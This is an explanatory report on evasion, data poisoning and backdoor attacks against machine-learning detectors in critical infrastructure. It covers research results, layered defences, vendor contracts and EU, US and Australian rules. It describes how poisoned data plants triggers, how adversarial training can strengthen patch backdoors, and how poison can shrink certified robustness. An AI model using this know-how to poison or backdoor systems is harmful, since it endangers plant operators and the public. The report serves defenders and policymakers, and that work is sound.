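| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

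Adversarial training helped against evasion on all three datasets, but it also made the backdoor much more reliable and reduced the amount of poison the attacker needed. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 15.2 per cent of the time on the ordinary network and 88.9 per cent on the adversarially trained one. A certified training method had the same side effect on handwritten digits, raising the backdoor's success rate from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent.

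Weng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small changes to the input. A bold patch that always appears with the same class is such a feature. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, published a review summary that favours this narrower finding over a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

Later results support the narrower reading. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested four backdoor attacks against four kinds of adversarial training. They also found that stronger training of the usual kind, which changes pixel values, made patch triggers more reliable up to a pixel-change limit of 12 out of 255. At a limit of 16, the triggers almost stopped working, but accuracy on clean data had fallen to about 70 per cent.

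Training against small shifts in the position of pixels worked much better on patch triggers than training against changes to pixel values. It cut one patch's success rate from 100 to 3 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 84 per cent. Training on random shifts lowered clean accuracy by about as much but left the trigger working 45 per cent of the time, so searching for the worst shift matters. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, training against shifts left it working about 80 per cent of the time, and training against changes to pixel values was more effective.

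A defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, and one trigger still worked 23 per cent of the time.

This combination isn't yet a joint defence against evasion and backdoors. Gao and colleagues used a pixel limit of 2 out of 255, a quarter of the usual limit for evasion tests on CIFAR-10, and measured only clean accuracy and resistance to triggers. Their adaptive attack failed, but they ran it against ordinary adversarial training rather than this combination. The attack worked less than half of the time even on an undefended model, so its failure is weak evidence. The later journal version, *On the Effectiveness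 of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, concludes that adversarial training with common kinds of perturbation works only against certain trigger patterns.

At the water plant, three short dips in a flow reading resemble a patch more than a faint overlay. Adversarial training might therefore make the dips easier for the detector to learn, but this is a guess based on results from photographs. A red team can check by planting the dips in a copy of the training data and training the detector on it with and without adversarial training.

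Adversarial training may also weaken some backdoor defences and strengthen others. Weng and colleagues tried two filters that look for poisoned examples in a network's internal activations. On ImageNet, at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 85 and 100 per cent of the pictures they removed were poisoned when the network was trained ordinarily, but only 13 and 10 per cent were when it was adversarially trained. Repair based on Neural Cleanse worked better on the adversarially trained network. After repair, a complex trigger still worked 4.0 per cent of the time on that network, compared with 39.8 per cent on the ordinary one.

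In these comparisons, the ordinary networks were trained on poisoned pictures with false labels, while the adversarially trained networks were given poisoned pictures with correct labels. Because the labelling differed too, it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the training method.

### Poison designed for a robust model

Robust training can help against poisoning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses adversarial training to prevent poison from lowering a model's overall accuracy. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, found a similar benefit in models trained for randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, poison designed for ordinary training cut a normal model's accuracy on the targeted class from 92.7 to 0.4 per cent. The same poison cut the accuracy of a model trained on noisy copies of the images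 only from 88.8 to 88.4 per cent.

But that poison had not been adapted to the defence. Mehra and colleagues then designed poison to shrink the certified radius, which is the largest change to an input that smoothing guarantees will not alter the output. They slightly altered training pictures of ships and left the labels correct. For the model trained on noisy copies, the average radius on clean pictures of ships fell from 0.521 to 0.059, and the share of ships classified correctly with any guarantee fell from 86 to 27 per cent. With two training methods that were more elaborate, the average radius fell less, by 36 and 46 per cent.

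In the units used earlier for the water plant, a radius of 0.521 covers an error of about 10 centimetres in the tank level, and a radius of 0.059 covers about 1 centimetre. The certificates remain mathematically valid after the poisoning, but they cover only very small errors.

An operator who looks only at the overall average could miss this damage. If ten classes start with the same radius and one loses as much as the ships did, the average falls by only about 9 per cent. The operator should therefore measure the radius separately for each class, or for each type of sabotage, on test data that the attacker could not reach.

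*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) describes a similar result by Wen and co-workers, who designed poisoned data that lowers an adversarially trained model's accuracy.

### Side effects on privacy and rare cases

Duddu and colleagues reviewed how seven defences affect eight risks, including threats to privacy and fairness. They suggest most interactions arise because a defence changes how much a model overfits (does better on its training data than on new data) or memorises individual examples.

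Duddu and colleagues predict an interaction by looking for a factor that affects both the defence and the risk. For example, adversarial training works better in a larger network, but a larger network also memorises poisoned data more easily. An operator who enlarges a network to make it robust may therefore also make it easier to poison. The prediction is only a guide, because several factors can have opposing effects. Duddu and colleagues also list 14 of the 56 combinations as unexplored.

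Several known side effects of these defences matter to infrastructure operators. Adversarial training makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, and it can leave some classes much less well protected than others. Removing outliers helps against poisoning but may discard data from small groups or, at a plant, data from rare storms.

Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Duddu and colleagues report conflicting results on whether this protects against poisoning, and most of the studies they cite found that it makes evasion easier. Explanations that show staff which readings led to an alarm can also help an attacker find a change that would prevent the alarm. The operator could show explanations only in the control room, not in any interface that outsiders can query.

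### One guarantee for poison and triggers

Some certified defences cover poisoned training data and a trigger in the live input together. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, extend randomized smoothing to the whole process of training and prediction:

1. A program draws k training records at random, so some may appear more than once.
2. It randomly changes some of the values in those records and in the live input.
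3. It trains a model on the altered records and asks for an answer.
4. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

The draws limit how many of the models see poisoned records, and the noise blurs the trigger. The certified radius is the number of training records an attacker could alter without changing the final answer, even with a trigger in the live input. Zhang and colleagues calculate the worst case from the models' vote, because there are too many possible poisoned datasets to test, with more than 10³⁰ ways to alter just ten records out of 1,000.

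If r of n training records are poisoned, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

(1 − r/n)ᵏ

With 50 poisoned records out of 10,000 and draws of 100, this is about 61 per cent.

The trigger is harder to handle. Suppose a simplified detector reads forty signals with two states each, such as valves that are open or shut, and the program flips each signal with a probability of 20 per cent. Each copy then has eight wrong signals on average. The table shows the share of votes the winning answer needs for the guarantee to hold. These illustrative figures come from the method's worst-case calculation.

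| Live signals the attacker can change | Poisoned training records | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 87.5% |
| 2 | None | 96.9% |
| 3 | None | 99.2% |
| 1 | 50 of 10,000 | 97.4% |

The last row is slightly conservative because it treats every model with a poisoned record as lost. Even so, few detectors are likely to reach 97 per cent agreement when each model learns from 100 altered records and a fifth of the live signals are wrong. A trigger of three short dips would change at least three readings. The method also needs categorical values, so engineers would have to sort flows and levels into bands.

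Zhang and colleagues describe earlier joint certificates for general models as practically ineffective when inputs have many values, and report that BagFlip does better against backdoors on images and malware. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) offers certificates for a simpler model, which classifies an input by a vote among the most similar training records. This approach might suit a small fault classifier. Neither method covers a supplier who tampers with the finished weights, so an operator cannot rely on a joint certificate alone.

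### Six layers against three attacks

The table sums up what each layer of defence can do against each attack.

| Layer | Evasion | Poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Leaves it alone | Stops changes after signing; leaves readings that were already false | Stops triggers added after signing; leaves tampered weights alone |
| Robust training | Weakens it within the tested limits | Weakens some poison, but not poison designed for it | Weakens some triggers and strengthens others |
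| Model inspection | Leaves it alone | Weakens it if tests on reference inputs reveal a shift | Weakens it by finding familiar triggers |
| Input checks | Stop readings that break a physical rule; weaken the rest | Weaken it if the same checks screen the training data | Stop triggers that break a rule or vanish in rounding |
| Monitoring | Weakens it by shortening the attack | Weakens it by revealing slow drift | Leaves a dormant backdoor alone; may reveal its use |
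| Fallback | Leaves the attack alone but limits the harm | Leaves the attack alone but limits the harm | Leaves the attack alone but limits the harm |

Robust training is the only layer in the table with strong evidence that it can make another attack easier. An operator should therefore add it only if evasion is a serious threat, and only after securing the training data. The water plant may benefit more from the tank equation, which doesn't make the detector easier to poison.

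The order of the layers matters too. When a reading arrives, the plant should check its signature before rounding it, because rounding changes the signed value. It should also run the tank equation before smoothing adds noise, because noisy copies of the levels and flows will no longer satisfy it. Engineers should screen the data before training the detector, then inspect the version that will go into service.

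An attacker can also combine methods, for example by planting a backdoor that activates only when a trigger and a small evasive change appear together. Separate tests for evasion and backdoors could miss such a backdoor.

### How much do three layers miss?

Suppose the water plant has three layers that can each raise an alarm, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

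0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose a fifth of each layer's misses have one common cause, such as the same poisoned history. That cause alone lets 2 per cent of attacks past all three layers. If p is the share each layer misses and β is the part of those misses with the common cause, the total is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 per cent, which is twenty times as many missed attacks as with independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 2 per cent. Halving the common cause, so that it accounts for a tenth of each layer's misses, would cut the total to about 1.1 per cent. The operator therefore gains much more from separating the existing layers than from buying another.

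These figures are illustrative and are based on random attacks. A real attacker will look for an attack that all three layers miss, so even the figure for independent layers is optimistic.

More layers also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of the three gives a verdict every minute and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal minutes. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is

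1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97 per cent

Operators can reduce this by requiring agreement, but they will then miss more attacks. This table assumes that the layers are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer | 0.1% | About 15,600 |
| At least two layers | 2.8% | About 157 |
| All three layers | 27.1% | About one every two years |

Requiring two layers to agree is a compromise that works less well when the same cause can trigger false alarms in both. If a fifth of each layer's false alarms have the same cause, such as a storm, the two-layer rule gives about 1,150 a year instead of 157. The plant could let a float switch that rarely gives a false alarm stop the pump by itself, but require two learned detectors to agree before anyone gets a call at night.

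### Which common causes to remove first

The worst causes of failure that the defences share are probably credentials, training data and vendors. Plants should usually separate credentials first, because that is cheapest and because shared credentials can also defeat layers that have nothing to do with AI. If one administrator's login can write to the historian, replace the model file and switch off monitoring, an intruder with that password can do all three. The plant can give these tasks to separate accounts without buying new equipment. If a small utility has only one person for all of them, an outside party could hold the account for the ledger or the logs.

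Poisoned data in one historian may affect several detectors trained on it, even if their designs differ. The evidence is mixed. Kravchik and colleagues' poison did not work on another type of network, but Mehra and colleagues' poison worked on models with different architectures and training methods. So an operator shouldn't count on different designs for protection. It is safer for at least one layer to use separate instruments or no training data.

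A shared vendor is harder to remove, because equipment stays in service for many years. At the next purchase, the plant could buy its monitoring from a different company than its detector. It should ask both companies which original model their products are built on, since it may be the same one. Each new vendor also adds an update channel and perhaps a remote login, so a second supplier is worthwhile only if the plant can manage both suppliers securely.

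### How priorities differ between sectors

A grid operator's load forecaster depends on outside weather data, so checks on that data come first. A second weather service can check both the live forecast and the temperature history used for retraining, provided that the two services don't share a source. Robust training also suits this case better than it suits the water plant. Most robust training is designed for small changes to the inputs, and a range check keeps an attacker's changes fairly small by rejecting unbelievable temperatures. Monitoring is unusually informative because the operator learns the true demand within a day. That is still too late for an attack timed for the coldest evening of the year, so the operator also needs spare generation and a simple backup forecast.

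A hospital that buys a model to read scans usually can't see the training data, and an outsider would normally have to break into its systems to alter a scan. Evidence from the supplier, signed weights, backdoor inspection and tests on local patients therefore deserve more attention than adversarial training. A defence that lowers accuracy on clean scans could harm patients every day, even if no attack ever comes. Adversarial training could also make it easier to find out whose scans the supplier used for training, and a filter that removes unusual scans could discard those showing rare diseases. The hospital should test the model separately on each patient group and keep enough clinicians to read urgent scans without the model.

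An enemy controls part of the scene in a military image classifier's pictures. It can cover a vehicle with a pattern without breaking into any computer system, so evasion with large, visible changes is the most immediate concern. The enemy may also be able to poison the training data by painting its vehicles. Suppose it paints a distinctive mark on its supply trucks for months, and analysts correctly label the pictures as trucks. A classifier retrained on those pictures may learn to associate the mark with trucks, and the enemy can then paint the mark on missile launchers to disguise them as trucks.

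Adversarial training made this kind of correctly labelled trigger more effective in Weng and colleagues' experiments. The military therefore has to test evasion and backdoor defences together. Before analysts approve field images for training, they should look for unusual marks that appear on only one type of vehicle. Radar or another sensor that doesn't detect paint would provide an independent check, and a person should compare its reading with the classifier's output before anyone acts on that output.

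## Who is responsible, and what do laws and standards require?

One organisation rarely controls all the defences around a model. At the water plant, a supplier may have trained the detector and signed its weights, a contractor may have connected it to the historian, and the operator decides who can write to the data. If the detector misses an overflow, each can blame the others. Contracts can assign much of this responsibility beforehand, but laws assign less of it because most official documents that mention attacks on AI are voluntary or not yet in force.

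### Five parties and one model

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | What easily falls between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as a weather service | Outside data before it arrives | A true record of sources and changes | Data that was already false when the supplier received it |
| Model developer | Training method and original weights | Filtering, security tests and known faults | Behaviour at a plant the developer has never seen |
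| Equipment vendor | The product around the model, and its updates | Telling buyers that the product contains AI | A backdoor in a model the vendor bought from the developer |
| Integrator | Connections, export scripts and accounts | Correct sensor names and units, and limited access | Changes made after the handover |
| Operator | Sensors, staff, historian and fallback | The decision to use the model, and physical safety | Changes the vendor makes remotely |

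One company often plays several of these roles. CISA compares the division of responsibility to cloud computing, where the customer and the provider each look after part of the system. It tells operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, and to get the commitment of senior leadership, including the chief executive. CISA and its partners also hold that people remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. An operator that pays a vendor to train a model still has to deal with an accident such as a tank overflow.

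### When a vendor retrains on plant data

Suppose the detector's vendor retrains it every three months on readings that the plant uploads. In March, a contractor falsifies some of the readings. The vendor trains a new version in April, and that version misses an overflow in June. The vendor and the plant can each blame the other, citing the bad data the plant supplied or the bad model the vendor trained on it.

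Both would be partly right. Only the operator could have compared the readings with a gauge on the tank, and only the vendor could have seen how much the new version differed from the old one. A contract can close the gap by giving each step to one party:

1. The operator investigates the period the readings cover, then signs the readings it releases.
2. The integrator, or whoever now maintains the export script, confirms that sensor names and units haven't changed.
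3. The vendor records which readings it used, trains the new version and sends the test results.
4. The operator runs its own secret reference inputs and approves or rejects the version.
5. The vendor keeps the previous version available in case the operator needs to go back to it.

The fourth step is easy to leave out because automatic updates are convenient. Without it, the vendor can in effect change the plant's alarm limits from outside. The contract should also specify who may halt retraining and who pays for an investigation. If the vendor pools readings from 30 plants, the first step covers only one, so the vendor has to be responsible for the other 29.

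### What to demand from vendors

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and an operator may not know that it is there. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to demand several things from vendors:

- a contract that sets out the product's AI features in detail
- a software bill of materials, along with information about where the models come from and where they are hosted
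- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on the use of plant data, covering where it is stored, how it travels and whether the vendor may train on it
- an answer on whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud
- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features on or off

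The demand for notice goes further than ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A poisoned model may contain no software bug to patch, so a vendor that reports only bugs could keep quiet about it. But the vendor has to notice the fault before reporting it, and it is unlikely to notice a dormant backdoor.

According to CISA, the minimum contents of a bill of materials are the same for AI as for any other software, and the G7 countries are still discussing extra entries for AI. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum without listing the training data. An operator worried about poisoning should ask the vendor to name the data sources and share the results of adversarial tests.

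The AI's off switch matters most during an attack. It should work from inside the plant, because an operator who has cut the vendor's connection can't use a switch in the vendor's cloud. The operator should also test what else stops working when the AI is off.

A large grid company can insist on all of these terms, but a town utility that buys one detector probably can't, and the vendor may offer only its standard contract. Utilities could ask for the terms together, or a law could require them.

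### The European Union's binding rule

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law requiring protection against these attacks. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, lists attacks that providers must address "where appropriate", including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples (the inputs used for evasion).

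The list doesn't include the word "backdoor", but a backdoor planted through training data or a pre-trained component would still fall under the two kinds of poisoning. It is less clear whether the article covers a provider that plants a backdoor in its own product, because the general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties" and the provider isn't a third party.

Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but not the success rate of attacks on it. A backdoored model can therefore come with an accuracy figure that is both high and correct. The article also doesn't define an "appropriate" level of robustness, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with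 machine-learning research, so that standards bodies have something to measure.

For critical infrastructure, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They apply to AI in medical devices, such as a hospital's scan reader, from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the critical infrastructure date from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

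The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which determines whether a model used in critical infrastructure is high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model used only for efficiency, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify.

The provider decides a system's intended purpose, which gives it some influence over whether the system counts as high-risk. The preamble to the original Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The same anomaly detector might therefore be high-risk if sold to prevent overflows but exempt if sold to catch intruders. A maintenance model sold to cut costs could also be exempt, unless its failure would endanger someone. An operator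 should ask which category the supplier has chosen, and why.

Even a high-risk detector may never have to comply with Article 15. According to Legal 500, systems on the market before the deadline are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. If OT lasts 15 years, a privately owned plant could install a detector in November 2027 and still be using it in 2042 without having to comply. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change, although retraining is when new poisoned data can enter the model.

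Providers of AI for critical infrastructure normally assess their own compliance, without an outside laboratory, though national authorities can ask for the documents later. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The Commission's guidance on how to plan this monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The duties begin three months after that deadline.

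### Who counts as the provider?

An operator can unintentionally become the provider by changing a model's purpose. For example, if a plant buys a model to cut pumping costs and then uses it to prevent overflows, the model may become a high-risk system and the plant may take over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the company that supplied the model must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

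The original supplier avoids this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers therefore have a reason to put that statement in every contract. An operator that overlooks it could become legally responsible for a model it can't inspect.

The Omnibus also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps with a backdoor in a purchased model, because the equipment vendor can no longer reasonably claim that it had no right to ask the supplier about the model. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, so the requirement does not help a vendor that builds on a free anomaly-detection library.

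*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a move to sector law for AI inside machinery, so Article 15 doesn't apply to such AI directly. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead. A pump with a built-in model may therefore come under a different law from a separate detector that watches the same pump.

Two other European laws are relevant to these attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components. If a high-risk AI product meets them and the manufacturer's declaration covers this, the Omnibus treats the product as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider must show accuracy and robustness separately. NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, requires operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents.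 These duties cover an operator's computer systems in general, so a regulator could ask about a poisoned data historian but has no specific test for one.

### American profiles and the reporting rule

NIST is writing two voluntary documents that could shape American practice. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley set out the plan for one of them in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. They want plant-monitoring systems that resist adversarial input, diagnostic tools that use AI bills of materials, and rigorous testing. They also call for adversarial robustness at every stage of a model's life, which would logically include training, but their plan doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to help write the profile, so they could ask for it to cover both threats. One stated aim of the profile is to help operators tell developers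 what they require, which would be useful to a utility that doesn't know what to put in a contract.

The other document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is further along. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It follows the outcomes in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting an incident or recovering from one, so it is easy to add to a security programme that already uses the framework. NIST is also preparing more detailed security controls for AI systems.

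Electric utilities already face binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards require owners of the main power grid to limit access to important systems, control changes and assess suppliers, and auditors check compliance. These controls make it harder to replace a model file, but they cover computer systems in general rather than training data specifically. They also focus on systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid almost immediately, so a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand could fall outside them.

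A wider duty to report attacks is close but not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

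The definition quoted there covers incidents that jeopardise the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information on an information system". It doesn't name any of the three attacks, so coverage would depend on how the attacker got in:

- An intruder who rewrites readings in the historian has damaged the integrity of information. The operator would have to report this if the effect was substantial.
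- An attacker who falsifies temperatures at a weather service has broken into somebody else's system. The utility might have to report it as a serious compromise of a third party.
- Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or posts misinformation on a public website hasn't broken into any system. The rule would probably not apply.

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the operator reasonably believes an incident has occurred. This is fair to an operator who discovers in November that an intruder poisoned the data in February, but an operator who never suspects poisoning doesn't have to report it.

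CISA's form could leave out the attack on the model even when a company reports the intrusion. The November 2026 version uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' methods. CISA's December 2025 guidance tells security teams to use ATLAS as well, because it covers attacks on AI. A report based on ATT&CK alone might record a stolen password but not what the intruder did to the training data.

Under the proposed rule, companies would keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). But a model may stay in service for ten years or more, so an operator should keep the poisoned data and the affected model for as long as any model derived from them is in use.

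### ETSI, Britain and Australia

CISA says existing international AI standards are written mostly for office IT, and that the lack of standards for operational technology is a problem. It still points operators to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI also has a guide to AI security and a report on data supply chain security. The baseline is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

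ETSI's baseline is based on the British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which is also voluntary and lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. British operators of essential services have separate legal duties to manage cyber risk and report serious incidents. As in the EU, those duties apply to their systems in general.

Australia connects its binding law to AI more directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), names data poisoning and model poisoning as attacks on AI. It explains that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 already requires operators to maintain a risk management programme, reduce hazards in their supply chains and report cyber incidents with a relevant or significant impact, including those that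 involve AI.

The factsheet also gives an example of poisoning through feedback, where attackers mark correct outputs as wrong. But CISC allows operators "broad discretion" in how they manage hazards, so one operator might test its models against poisoning every year while another might only mention the risk in a single sentence of its programme.

| Instrument | Status | Attacks named | Evidence required | Who checks |
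|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Evasion and poisoning; backdoors only by implication | Technical documentation and stated accuracy | Usually the provider itself; authorities may ask later |
| Australia's 2018 Act | In force | Poisoning, in CISC's factsheet | Risk programme and incident reports | The regulator |
| CIRCIA rule | Under review on 11 November 2026 | None in the definition of an incident | Incident reports | CISA, which could issue subpoenas |
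| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Evasion and poisoning | Tests, logs and proof of vendors' audits | Nobody |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | Plan of April 2026 | Evasion | None yet | Nobody |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Arranged by security outcome, not by attack | None required | Nobody |

### Should testing and reporting be compulsory?

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, supports binding requirements but wants the tools for meeting them to exist first. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk AI rules, she said this was "not about backing down from the rules", as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the delay was inevitable because the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet,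 according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they have only given the EU more time.

The case for waiting is stronger for security than for many other parts of the law. Without an agreed test, neither a provider nor an inspector can know what "appropriate" robustness means. A hurried standard could also set the wrong test. If it borrowed the usual limit for images, a detector could pass but still fail when someone falsifies two sensors by a large amount. The buyer, seeing a certificate, would have less reason to test the detector independently.

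Every system sold before December 2027 may stay outside the rules for its whole service life, long after the delay ends. This gives a supplier that expects to fail a future test a reason to sell early. Operators can protect themselves by writing Article 15's requirements into contracts now, along with their own threat model and pass mark.

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about reporting cyber incidents. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argues that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Zack Finstad of the technology company Logically calls the draft requirements "important and impactful" because they would apply across sectors. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), lists industry's objections to the draft: it covers too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents,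 does too little to align with other reporting rules and collects sensitive information from victims.

The worry about volume is reasonable, because if each of the more than 300,000 organisations covered filed only one report a year, CISA would receive over 800 a day. Staff could miss a rare case of poisoning among them, just as an operator can miss a real alarm among too many false ones. An attacker who obtained a collection of detailed reports would also learn which defences had failed.

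These are good reasons to narrow the rule, but they are less convincing as reasons to have no rule. Voluntary reports can't show how often attackers target infrastructure AI, because a company that discovers a poisoned detector may choose not to report it. CISA could learn much more by adding one question to the reports it already plans to require, about whether the intruder had write access to a model or its training data. An operator with good provenance records could answer within the 72 hours allowed.
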